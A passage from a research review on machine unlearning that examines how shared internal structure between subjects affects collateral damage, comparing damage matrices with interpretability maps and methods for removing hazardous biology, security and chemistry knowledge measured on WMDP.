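Wybitul and colleagues changed the model instead, adapting a training method that steers knowledge of one subject into chosen weights. The method was developed from gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024. When a network trains on a text, it makes its predictions in a forward pass, then computes the gradients used to change its weights in a backward pass. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged but blocks some gradients on the backward pass, depending on the text, so the experimenter can choose which parts of the network learn from which texts.

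Wybitul's team used selective gradient masking, a variant of gradient routing that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The original version blocks gradients at the activations, which also distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers, and it still lets some of the other weights learn from the restricted text. Selective masking computes every gradient normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the weights change.

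Each of the model's 16 layers reserves one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The training text is English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7 per cent of the tokens. Masking treats the articles in three ways.

| Articles | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Normal | Gradients for unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
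| A random 10% of the others | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |
| The remaining 90% | Normal | Normal | All |

Training on the biology articles can change only the reserved weights. The rest of the network learns from the 10 per cent sample to predict text about other subjects without those weights.

Although most articles outside biology still update the whole model, what it learns from related text tends to end up in the reserved part, along with what it learns from the labelled text. This effect, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption, helps preserve the separation. When they routed only the word "California" to a single entry of a model's residual stream, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that entry too. Shilov and colleagues saw something similar in a model with weights reserved for Spanish. Even with all masking switched off,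 Spanish text produced much stronger gradients in those weights than English text did.

### Six models and three measures

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of 254 million weights each, using masking for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps, with the masked steps at the end. Scattering those steps at random would have produced a lot of separation even at 20 per cent, because of absorption, and made the models harder to tell apart. They kept the reserved weights after training, whereas the masking method's inventors delete them to remove a capability. The unlearning algorithms received no information about which weights were reserved.

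To check that the models really differed, the team took blocks of text from biology, from neighbouring subjects (medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment) and from everything else. They averaged each block's final-layer activations and scaled the result to length one, so that every block became a point and every subject a cloud of points. They then compared the clouds with three measures:

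- The variance entanglement score is the ratio from Zhao and colleagues.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares how close points are within each cloud with how close they are to points in the other cloud.
- Sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and averages the squared distance that points on each line would have to move to turn one cloud into the other.

Biology separated from the other subjects on all three measures as masking increased. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent masking, dividing the models into three that were more entangled and three that were more separated. As a control, the researchers also compared the neighbouring subjects with everything else. Masking treated these two groups identically, but they also separated, though only a quarter to a third as much as biology did from everything else. Absorption could explain this, since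 chemistry and medicine articles contain unlabelled biology.

All three measures are calculated from the same points, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent measures would be. They also don't directly measure weights, computing steps or earlier layers. Separate clouds at the final layer are weak evidence of separate machinery, because the school subjects that Armstrong and colleagues studied were easy to tell apart in the activations but didn't have their own neurons. Masking provides stronger evidence, because it forced biology articles to train different weights.

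### Damage at equal forgetting

The team then unlearned biology from all six models and compared them at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table compares the model trained without masking with the models trained with the most masking. None of the unlearning methods trained on the neighbouring subjects, so no retain set protected those subjects.

| Unlearning method | Extra damage to retained text without masking | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
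|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times, with the same two groups of models |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times, but the 20% model did as well as the separated group | No clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent damaged retained text most in the model without masking, at every level of forgetting. The damage also divided the models into the same groups as the entanglement measures, with a gap between 40 and 60 per cent. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's damage to neighbouring subjects was too small to show an order.

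The earlier finding was that text similarity alone predicts much of the damage from unlearning. Here the damage differed between models by a factor of about four, even though the texts were identical for every model. Unlearning may well damage performance on similar texts together, but the amount of damage also depends on the model.

### What else the masking changed

The researchers acknowledge that they changed the training procedure, which may have altered properties other than entanglement. Location is a likely one, because masking separates biology from other subjects and also concentrates it in a small part of the network. An unlearning method might do less harm simply because its target is compact.

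Masking also trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which were set to zero on a tenth of the non-biology articles. The model might therefore tolerate later damage to those weights unusually well. Being able to work without the biology weights seems to be largely what it means not to share them, but an ordinary model might have separate structure for two subjects without ever having had this training. A useful control would be to reserve weights for a random 3.7 per cent of articles, apply the same masks, and then unlearn biology. If the collateral damage fell in this model too, the separation of biology couldn't be the whole explanation.

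There is also only one trained model at each level of masking. The error bars come from repeating the unlearning with five random seeds, so they leave out variation between training runs. The odd result for the 20 per cent model under RMU could be a quirk of that model. The models also began with different losses, so the same rise of 0.4 may mean that unlearning removed a different share of each model's knowledge of biology.

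None of this seems likely to reverse the main finding, since a fourfold difference appeared under two quite different unlearning methods. The experiment is good evidence that separating subjects during training reduces collateral damage, and reasonable evidence that reduced sharing is the cause.

### Could the damage alone rank the models?

We can use the six models from Wybitul and colleagues for a simple calibration test of whether damage can measure sharing. The test is whether we could rank the models by amount of masking if we saw only the damage from unlearning. This analysis is a reinterpretation of their results, and they didn't address this question in their paper.

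With weighted gradient ascent, we could pick out the three more entangled models from the six and identify the most entangled one, which was trained without masking. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six and three ways to choose one of those three, so the chance of guessing both correctly is 1 in 60.

With RMU, we would put four models in the low-damage group and two in the high-damage group. Both high-damage models would be entangled ones, but two models picked at random would both be entangled one time in five (3 of the 15 possible pairs). We would also wrongly conclude that the 20 per cent model kept biology well separated from other subjects.

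The results for weight divergence regularization are harder to interpret. The average damage to the neighbouring subjects put all six models in the correct order, which would have a 1 in 720 chance of happening if every order were equally likely. That is decent evidence of a trend. But the error bars overlap, so we couldn't confidently place any single model, and another run might well swap two of them.

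We also couldn't compare damage across methods, because damage to retained text was about a hundred times smaller under RMU than under weight divergence regularization. The most entangled model under RMU would therefore look far less entangled than the most separated model under weight divergence regularization.

A damage matrix requires even more, because it compares different subjects within one model. The results allow a rough check of this too. On the entanglement measures, which are logarithmic, biology separated from its neighbouring subjects only about two thirds as much as from everything else. If the logarithm of the damage fell in proportion to the separation, a fourfold reduction in damage to retained text would imply a reduction of about 2.5 times for the neighbouring subjects (4^(2/3)). Under weighted gradient ascent, the reduction for those subjects was also about fourfold.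 The proportional rule is only a guess and the figures are rounded, but there is no sign that the difference in separation affected the damage.

So the experiment gives much stronger support to the claim that sharing causes damage than to the claim that damage reveals sharing. The second claim also depends on how often damage occurs without much sharing. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 pairs of subjects share a lot of structure, and 9 of those 10 show large damage. Of the other 90 pairs, 27 also show large damage, because their tests are fragile or the retain set left them out. Only a quarter of the pairs with large damage (9 of 36) then share a lot of structure.

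The six models provide some evidence about the 9 in 10 rate but none about the 27 in 90 rate, because the experiment held the tests and retain sets constant. Estimating the second rate would require models with known amounts of sharing between several subjects, tests of varying fragility, and several retain sets. This looks feasible, since *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) already describes 800-million-weight models with a separate module for each of four dual-use domains.

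### Networks that generalise late

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does poorly on new data for a long time, then suddenly improves. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) compared image classifiers before and after grokking. In one network, the similarity between the gradients for the images to be forgotten and those to be retained fell from 0.999 to 0.426. The similarity between the two sets' representations, measured by centred kernel alignment, also fell, from 0.459 to 0.129.

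The paper's main comparison uses accuracy after unlearning, which favours the grokked networks because they were more accurate to begin with. Measuring each network's fall in accuracy from its own starting point gives more mixed results. The table shows these falls for a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) after unlearning 15 per cent of the images in two of its ten classes. Each cell gives the fall in percentage points, first for the network before grokking and then for the network after grokking.

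| Unlearning algorithm | Forget images | Retained images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.8, 29.1 | 4.0, 19.0 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent plus retraining | 29.0, 52.9 | 17.4, 15.7 | 4.9, 4.7 |
| SCRUB (imitation of the original network on retained images only) | 0.9, 20.5 | 0.7, 10.3 | 0.7, −1.2 |
| Fisher forgetting (targeted noise in the weights) | 2.7, 19.6 | 2.1, 0.6 | 2.0, −0.2 |

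The grokked network forgot more than the early-stopped one in every row, so the rows don't compare the two at equal forgetting. Per point of forgetting, the grokked network lost less accuracy on retained images under three of the algorithms but more under gradient ascent (0.65 points against 0.38). It lost less accuracy on new images under all four. A fifth algorithm, plain fine-tuning, badly damaged the early-stopped network without making it forget anything.

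Grokking changes much more than the amount of sharing, since the later network has had far more training and fits its training images perfectly. Liang and Li acknowledge that the causal mechanism needs more work. Their language experiment doesn't isolate the cause either, because it compares facts that one model learned early with facts it learned late, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

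Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, intervened on the representations more directly. They first trained a Llama model to move its representations of the forget text away from those of the retain text, without explicitly training it to forget, and then ran a standard unlearning method. This raised a combined score for forgetting and retention from 0.734 to 0.771 with one method and from 0.654 to 0.704 with another, compared with spending the same total training on unlearning alone. However, the separation stage had already cut a measure of how readily the model reproduced the forget text from 0.890 to 0.434, so some of the gain may come from forgetting that happened before unlearning began.

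### The same facts in different passages

How a model shares structure between two facts may depend on how its training text presented them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned three language models on facts about invented people. Some copies were trained on a separate text for each fact, and others on short biographies that combined the same facts. The researchers then unlearned some of the facts and plotted how much of the rest the model retained at each level of forgetting. An area of about 0.5 under this curve means that the model loses the targeted facts and the remaining facts at similar rates.

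Models that had learned the facts separately scored around 0.6 or more. With the woven biographies, the score was close to 0.5 in nearly every case, so unlearning one fact about a person also removed the others. Writing each fact in its own sentence within the biography helped, and so did unlearning whole biographies instead of single facts. Using several paraphrases of the facts to be forgotten made unlearning harder, while using several paraphrases of the retained facts made it easier. Paraphrasing both improved the trade-off overall.

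Wu and colleagues didn't measure the models' internal structure, so shared structure is only a likely explanation for their results. They suggest that a model trained on biographies may attach all the facts about a person to the name. This would fit the editing results, where facts about one subject had nearly the same key. Their experiments also used fine-tuning, and a model may store facts differently when it learns them from billions of pages.

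Even so, both groups of models had learned the same facts and had the same ones removed, yet the damage differed. A large value in a damage matrix may therefore reflect how often writers put two topics in the same sentence. Another model that had learned both topics just as well could lose one without the other.

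## Do damage maps agree with maps drawn by interpretability methods?

Interpretability researchers examine a trained network's activations and weights to work out how it computes its answers. They have several ways to map which skills share structure, some of which don't involve removing anything. A damage matrix that matched a map made without removal would be more credible, because fragile tests and badly chosen retain sets can distort the matrix but not the map. The comparison is difficult because each method uses a different definition of sharing.

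### What counts as sharing

The simplest maps compare activations, as do the entanglement scores for the models with reserved biology weights. A researcher runs the model on texts about two subjects, finds the main direction of the activations for each subject at one layer, and measures the angle between them. A small angle counts as sharing. The choice of layer matters. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that erasing a direction associated with truthfulness lowered MMLU scores more at layers 15 and 30 than at layer 7. The paper suggests that this is because concepts become more mixed in deeper layers. If so, a map of layer 7 would understate the sharing.

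Researchers can draw a finer map using the features found by sparse autoencoders. On this map, two skills share structure if they activate the same features, or features with similar directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, features with related meanings formed clusters. But a feature can be active without affecting the answer. A French text will probably activate features for French whether the model is translating it or counting its commas. To learn whether a skill needs a feature, researchers have to draw a damage map by removing the feature and testing the skill, as in the earlier experiments on French.

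Other researchers group neurons that tend to be active together into modules, or look for the circuit behind each task and count the parts that two circuits share.

### Modules of neurons

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for modules in three Qwen2.5 models without choosing the skills in advance. Their algorithm sorts neurons and sample texts together into a fixed number of modules. It moves each neuron, then each text, to the module that most increases the product of the average activation within modules and a score that rewards modules of similar size. It repeats this until no move increases the product.

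The modules corresponded to recognisable skills, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 modules instead of ten, a general programming module split into more specialised ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. In the largest model, a simple classifier given only the activity levels of 15 modules identified a text's category correctly about 82 per cent of the time.

This map can't show that two modules share neurons, because the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module. Sharing appears only indirectly, when texts from different categories activate the same modules. The programming, mathematics and science modules also lay close together in a plot of the neurons. This fits the earlier finding that removing code neurons harms school maths, but both results come from neurons' activity on different kinds of text, so they aren't independent. Yu and colleagues'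 main tests also measure how much the modules reveal about a text, not whether the model needs them.

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used pruning to estimate how much each part of three Llama-family models mattered to various datasets, and labelled the datasets with the skills they require. They then grouped skills that depend on similar parts of the model. The groups didn't match standard psychological categories such as memory, executive function and social cognition. Fine-tuning only the parts tied to a group of skills gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning an equal number of random parts.

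Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing neurons for one domain mostly spared the other three. The two studies used different models and methods, but their tests may explain more of the disagreement. Bhandari and colleagues inferred skills from multiple-choice datasets, which usually require several skills at once. If most of the datasets require reading and recall, a map built from them will probably show every skill depending on the same parts of the network.

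### Circuits with few parts in common

Some neuroscientists argue that the brain handles language separately from reasoning and knowledge of the world. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tests for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The "formal" tasks concern grammar and word meaning, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The "functional" tasks include remembering which object is in which box, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming capital cities.

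They treat a model as a graph, in which every connection carries the output of one attention head or MLP block to a later one. For each task, they pair a sentence with an altered version that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They estimate how much each connection matters and keep the most important ones, while all the others carry activations from the altered sentence. The measure of success is faithfulness:

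F = (score with the circuit − score with everything altered) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything altered).

If the full model scores 0.8, the fully altered one −0.8 and the circuit 0.56, then F is 1.36 ÷ 1.6 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues chose the smallest circuit with an F of at least 0.85 for each task. On average, the circuit contained 0.71 per cent of a model's connections for subject–verb agreement and 3 per cent for a task about the colours of objects.

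The circuits had few connections in common. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs. Two random circuits that each contained 2 per cent of the connections would score about 0.01, so the overlap is greater than chance, but it barely distinguishes formal pairs from mixed ones. The clearest exception was a pair of nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which scored 0.43. Every circuit included every MLP block. Excluding the connections common to all the tasks lowered the overall median only from 0.11 to 0.10.

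Hanna and colleagues also ran each task through the other tasks' circuits and measured faithfulness again. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, so even within a group, one task's circuit typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. Between the groups, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks still separated from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole heads and blocks, or from neurons, instead of connections.

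This cross-task faithfulness is close to the reverse of a damage matrix. An experimenter measures damage by removing A's parts and seeing how much performance B loses, and measures cross-task faithfulness by disabling everything except A's parts and seeing how much B keeps. The two measures can give opposite impressions even when both are correct. Suppose A and B both need part 1, A also needs part 2, and B also needs part 3. Removing parts 1 and 2 disables B completely, which looks like heavy sharing. But keeping only those two parts also disables B, because part 3 is missing, so the faithfulness is zero. Backups can produce the opposite disagreement. If B can use either part 1 or part 3, removing A's circuit does B no harm, yet A's circuit is enough to perform B because it includes part 1.

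In Han and colleagues' damage matrix, removing neurons for one language task harmed other language tasks but barely affected other domains. This division resembles cross-task faithfulness much more than circuit overlap. That makes sense because the Jaccard index, which measures overlap, gives every connection equal weight. Two grammar circuits could share only a tenth of their connections and still fail together if that tenth includes the step that determines whether the subject is plural.

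### Whole neurons or subspaces

A damage map also depends on what the experimenter is willing to count as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, showed that two skills can look completely mixed when one removes neurons and fairly separate when one removes subspaces of the same network. They measured separation with a double dissociation index:

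DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the losses in accuracy on each task when the experimenters ablate the part meant for it, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses when they ablate the part meant for the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller of s₁ and s₂ exceeds the larger of c₁ and c₂. It is 1 if each ablation eliminates performance on its intended task and does not affect the other.

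To find the parts, Saha and colleagues multiply the activations by a matrix Q and split the resulting coordinates into a block for each task and a remainder. They train Q so that each block alone carries enough information for its task. The three levels of the study differ in what Q may do:

- At the level of neurons, Q can only reorder the activations, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the activations, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to each other.
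- At the linear level, Q can also stretch and skew them within limits, so the subspaces may meet at other angles.

Rotating the axes is enough to separate the earlier pair of skills, whose directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If two directions are 45 degrees apart, erasing one by ordinary projection would halve the other's signal. With skewed axes that run along the two directions, setting the first coordinate to zero leaves the second signal intact.

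Saha and colleagues' main tests used recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step. Each network had 256 units and learned eleven simple tasks from neuroscience. The table includes two of these tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh units, whose activity lies between −1 and 1, and others used softplus units, whose activity is always positive.

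| Parts removed | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better set of neurons raised the tanh result only from 0.00 to 0.08. Anyone who had lesioned neurons in this network would have concluded that the two tasks share machinery, but that conclusion would have mostly reflected the choice to lesion neurons. Similarly, the school subjects that Armstrong and colleagues failed to separate in language models may occupy different subspaces of the same neurons.

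With enough freedom, Q might separate tasks that actually share structure. Saha and colleagues checked this with tasks that overlap by design. One pair used the same comparison of stimuli with and without a delay, and another used it with and without a distracting second set of stimuli. Even at the most favourable linear setting, the index for these pairs never exceeded about 0.05. This check is useful, but an index of zero can't distinguish tasks that share everything from tasks where one contains the other, because the index requires damage to be selective in both directions.

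In a second experiment, ten tanh networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Only linear subspaces separated the two judgements.

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The average intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the average unintended losses are 0.036 and 0.026, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. The highest possible index is only about 0.37, because guessing gives 50 per cent on these two-way choices. Indices are therefore hard to compare between tasks with different chance levels. Random matrices with the same amount of stretching gave an average index of 0.0009, and matrices trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010, so flexibility alone didn't produce the result.

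Erasing the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. The networks therefore showed a clear double dissociation but also contained structure that both tasks needed, similar to the case Chater warned about, where tasks differ in only a small component.

The two kinds of map conflict directly in the same networks. Using regression, Saha and colleagues found single directions in the activations that tracked motion and colour well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76). A map based on where information can be read would have marked these directions, but erasing any one of them changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent.

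The paper's abstract describes syntax and semantics as separating under subspace ablation, but the ablation experiments cover only the recurrent networks. The evidence for GPT-2 XL and two smaller language models comes from a retrieval test, in which the researchers looked for a sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace. Neighbours in the syntax subspace should have the same grammar but different words, and those in the semantic subspace should be paraphrases.

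Saha and colleagues scored each subspace by how much more accurate it was than the other at its own task, as a fraction of its own accuracy. For the single nearest neighbour in GPT-2 XL, both scores were 0 when the subspaces had to consist of whole neurons. With linear subspaces, the scores were 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for semantics. The linear subspaces clearly carry different information, but nobody erased one to see whether the model became ungrammatical. Saha and colleagues call such behavioural tests a natural next step. Until someone runs them, the language results belong with the activation maps rather than the damage maps.

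### Does locating knowledge help to remove it?

If a map correctly shows where a model keeps a fact, changing those parts should remove the fact with less damage elsewhere. ROME's designers followed this reasoning when they used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing restores activations one part at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues argued that localising facts this way doesn't help with editing, and in 2025 Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unlearning. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), success in both cases did not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods picked out.

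Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the result depends on the localisation method. Causal tracing and similar methods look for parts that affect the final answer, whereas Guo and colleagues looked for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these are the layers where a simple classifier becomes much better at reading the sport from the activations. Later parts of the network then turn the retrieved fact into words.

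The researchers edited three models of 7 to 9 billion weights to complete sentences about 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport. Each method could change only its chosen parts of the model, and the number of weights was matched between methods. On multiple-choice questions, only the edits to the retrieval layers still worked well, beating edits guided by other localisation methods by more than 40 per cent. The researchers then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the retrieval layers.

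Guo and colleagues think output-based methods tend to select the parts that put facts into words, which are easy to find because they directly affect the answer. Editing these parts can block one form of answer without removing the fact. After these edits, a classifier could still identify the original sport from early layers almost perfectly.

The reduction in collateral damage was smaller. On a second set of facts, editing the retrieval layers affected similar facts slightly less than editing other parts did. When the edits covered every athlete in one sport instead of a selection, the choice of parts made little difference overall.

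All these experiments compare one estimate of location with another. Boglioni and colleagues point out that scoring a localisation method against weights chosen by another method is circular, because it measures only whether the two methods agree. Comparing a damage map with an interpretability map has the same problem, since the two maps could agree and both be wrong.

They solved this by deciding the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. The people were in six groups, and training on text about each group could change only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Details about three groups were to be forgotten and details about the other three retained, so the two sets of details lay in different weights.

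The researchers then measured whether unlearning mainly changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no precision and 1 means perfect precision. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, scored only 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights, which scored 0.915. The method given the correct weights also did well at preserving the details meant to be kept, and fewer of the forgotten addresses came back after further training on other data than with SimNPO. For some other kinds of personal detail, the two methods were equally resistant to this retraining.

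Localisation therefore seems to help when it is right. This is compatible with the earlier negative results, which show that popular localisation methods aren't good enough. Knowing the weights may not account for the whole gap, though, because the informed method uses gradient difference and SimNPO doesn't.

In these experiments, AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect a stored collection of other knowledge, couldn't remove one set of details selectively when the retained details had a similar structure. Stronger settings lowered performance on both sets almost equally. This is more worrying for damage maps, because a damage matrix would show heavy sharing even though training had written the two sets into entirely different weights.

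The damage may still reflect some other kind of sharing. The reserved weights were scattered at random, so a single neuron would have had weights from several groups. Both sets of details probably also passed through the same steps for recognising a name and writing an answer. But if a damage score is meant to show where a model stores knowledge, this result is a false positive.

### Similarity and the spread of damage

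An interpretability map may predict which capabilities a removal will harm even if it doesn't show where to intervene. The best evidence comes from editing facts, where similarity between activations predicted side effects on other facts better than similarity between gradients did. Maps predict damage to broader capabilities much less consistently.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that the effects of unlearning a model's cautious behaviour on one topic spread more to topics whose activations in an early layer were more similar to the target's. They compared only two targets and reported no correlation coefficient, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

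Image generators show a similar pattern. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) estimates how entangled a concept such as "snake" or "car" is with its neighbours, then measures how well the neighbours survive its removal. Averaged over four removal methods, the preservation scores for five concepts fell with each increase in estimated entanglement, an ordering that would occur by chance one time in 120. But the scores fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent, and the rank correlations for single methods ranged from −0.2 to −0.7. One aggressive method scored below 27 per cent on all five concepts, so the choice of method mattered far more than the choice of concept.

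The removal method can even reverse the relationship. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores facts by how strongly they connect to other facts in a language model. Before unlearning, well-connected facts were easier to recall, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after a method that overwrites the model's answers with substitutes. They turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent with a penalty on other changes. The same internal map would therefore have to be interpreted differently for different removal methods.

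### Agreements and disagreements

The table collects the clearest cases. Some rows combine studies of different models, so a disagreement could also come from the models themselves.

| Case | Interpretability map | Damage map | What the result could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and reasoning | One group's circuits rarely perform the other's tasks | Removing one group's neurons mostly spares the other | Agreement, though both methods select parts using pairs of nearly identical inputs |
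| Pairs of single facts | Similar activations | Larger side effects from editing | Agreement, either because the facts share structure or because their wording is similar |
| Different grammar tasks | Circuits have few connections in common | Removing one task's neurons harms the others | A few common connections may be essential to all of them |
| Six tasks studied by Li and Subramani | Separate circuit for each task, with some parts in all of them | A task's own circuit matters little more than another's | Parts that every task needs may account for most of the damage |
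| School subjects | A classifier tells them apart | Removing one subject's neurons harms the others | They may use different subspaces of the same neurons, or the model may not use the differences |
| Motion and colour in Saha and colleagues' networks | Single directions track each one | Erasing a direction does almost nothing | The network may not use these directions, or may hold the information elsewhere too |
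| Invented people in Boglioni and colleagues' models | Details lie in separate weights (known from training) | AlphaEdit damages both sets | They may share retrieval steps, or the method may be imprecise |

None of these studies compares a full damage matrix for broad capabilities with an independently drawn map of the same model. Han and colleagues come closest, with tables of damage and neuron overlap for the same 46 tasks. But both tables depend on the same selected neurons, so a mistake in the selection would affect both. Wybitul and colleagues relate internal separation to damage across six models, but they remove only one subject.

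A proper comparison would need to allow for similarity between the texts, since similar texts tend to produce both similar activations and shared damage. Suppose that, across all pairs of subjects, damage has a correlation of 0.6 with internal similarity and 0.8 with text similarity, and that the two similarities have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The correlation between damage and internal similarity with text similarity held constant is then

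(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.04 ÷ 0.43 = 0.09.

An apparently good match between the maps would almost disappear. The comparison should also use a directional map, such as cross-task faithfulness, because angles and Jaccard indices are symmetric and can't match an asymmetric damage matrix. To judge whether the remaining correlation is larger than chance, researchers could shuffle the subject names in one map many times and recompute the correlation each time. Shuffling individual cells would be too lenient, because all the cells in a row come from the same removal.

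## How cleanly have harmful skills been separated from useful ones?

A developer who wants to publish a model without its most dangerous knowledge needs to know whether they can remove hazardous biology and keep medicine, or remove offensive hacking and keep network defense. These skills are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to make the removal more precise, and their results help show how much of the earlier collateral damage came from crude methods.

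### The standard exam and the subjects next to it

Most of this work uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), an exam that Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology (1,273), computer security (1,987) and chemistry (408). The designers filtered out the most sensitive material before publishing, so the exam measures knowledge close to the hazardous kind. Random guessing gives a score of 25 per cent.

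Li, Pan and colleagues also introduced RMU, the method that misdirects a model's activations at one layer when it processes text to be forgotten. RMU brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance, while the overall MMLU score barely changed. Scores in college biology and college computer science were mostly preserved, but scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target, fell sharply.

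Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found a similar pattern when they ran RMU on Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2 to 22.9 per cent, while average accuracy on MMLU's biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7 to 72.7 per cent. Their main comparison doesn't list virology separately, but it includes a score that combines the share of hazardous accuracy removed with the share of virology accuracy kept. This score implies that virology accuracy fell from 53.6 to about 36 per cent, a loss of roughly 60 per cent of the model's accuracy above chance.

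A loss like this can easily go unnoticed in a broad exam's overall score. Virology accounts for 166 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, so a 25-point fall in virology would lower that score by just 0.3 points.

### Removing three hazardous subjects in turn

*Where, What, and How to Forget* describes a method called LOCUS, which starts from pairs of questions on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless. It has three stages:

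1. To find the parts that matter, LOCUS copies a part's activations from the harmless question into the model's run on the hazardous one, and checks whether the model becomes less sure of the right answer. It also tries the reverse copy. It narrows the search from layers to blocks to single matrices, keeping the top fifth each time, and then selects the most influential 1 per cent of weights in the remaining matrices.
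2. To find the hazardous directions, it subtracts each harmless activation from its hazardous partner, which cancels much of what the two questions have in common. It removes from the main directions of these differences anything that also lies along the main directions of ordinary text, then erases what is left.
3. It finishes with 100 steps of unlearning on the selected weights. At each step, it first removes the part of the gradient that lies along the gradients for ordinary text.

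The paper reports test scores on all three hazardous subjects after each was removed from a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The losses, in percentage points, form a small damage matrix.

| Removed subject | Loss on hazardous biology | Loss on hazardous computer security | Loss on hazardous chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 27.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Computer security | 0.7 | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Chemistry | 0.5 | 0.7 | 21.0 |

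When one subject is removed, the loss on each other subject is less than 4 per cent of the loss on the removed one, and most of these collateral losses are about as large as the variation between runs. Every pair of subjects forms a double dissociation, meaning that removing either subject harms it much more than it harms the other. The pattern was the same in two smaller models.

The subjects may still share structure that LOCUS didn't need to alter. For each pair, the paper compared the 16 main hazardous directions of one subject with those of the other. The overlap was 0.08 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same subspace. Two random sets of 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions would have an average overlap of 16 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.004. Some of the excess probably comes from directions common to all technical text.

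The paper doesn't report a similar matrix for a cruder method, so we can't tell from this one whether LOCUS was responsible for the clean separation. The paper does compare methods on general ability, using versions of Qwen3-8B with roughly equal forgetting.

| Method | Average on hazardous subjects | MMLU | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 67.4% | 8.42 |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 39.8% | 56.8% | 14.85 |
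| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 60.2% | 11.20 |
| Intervention on representations | 42.9% | 62.5% | 9.85 |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 64.9% | 8.91 |

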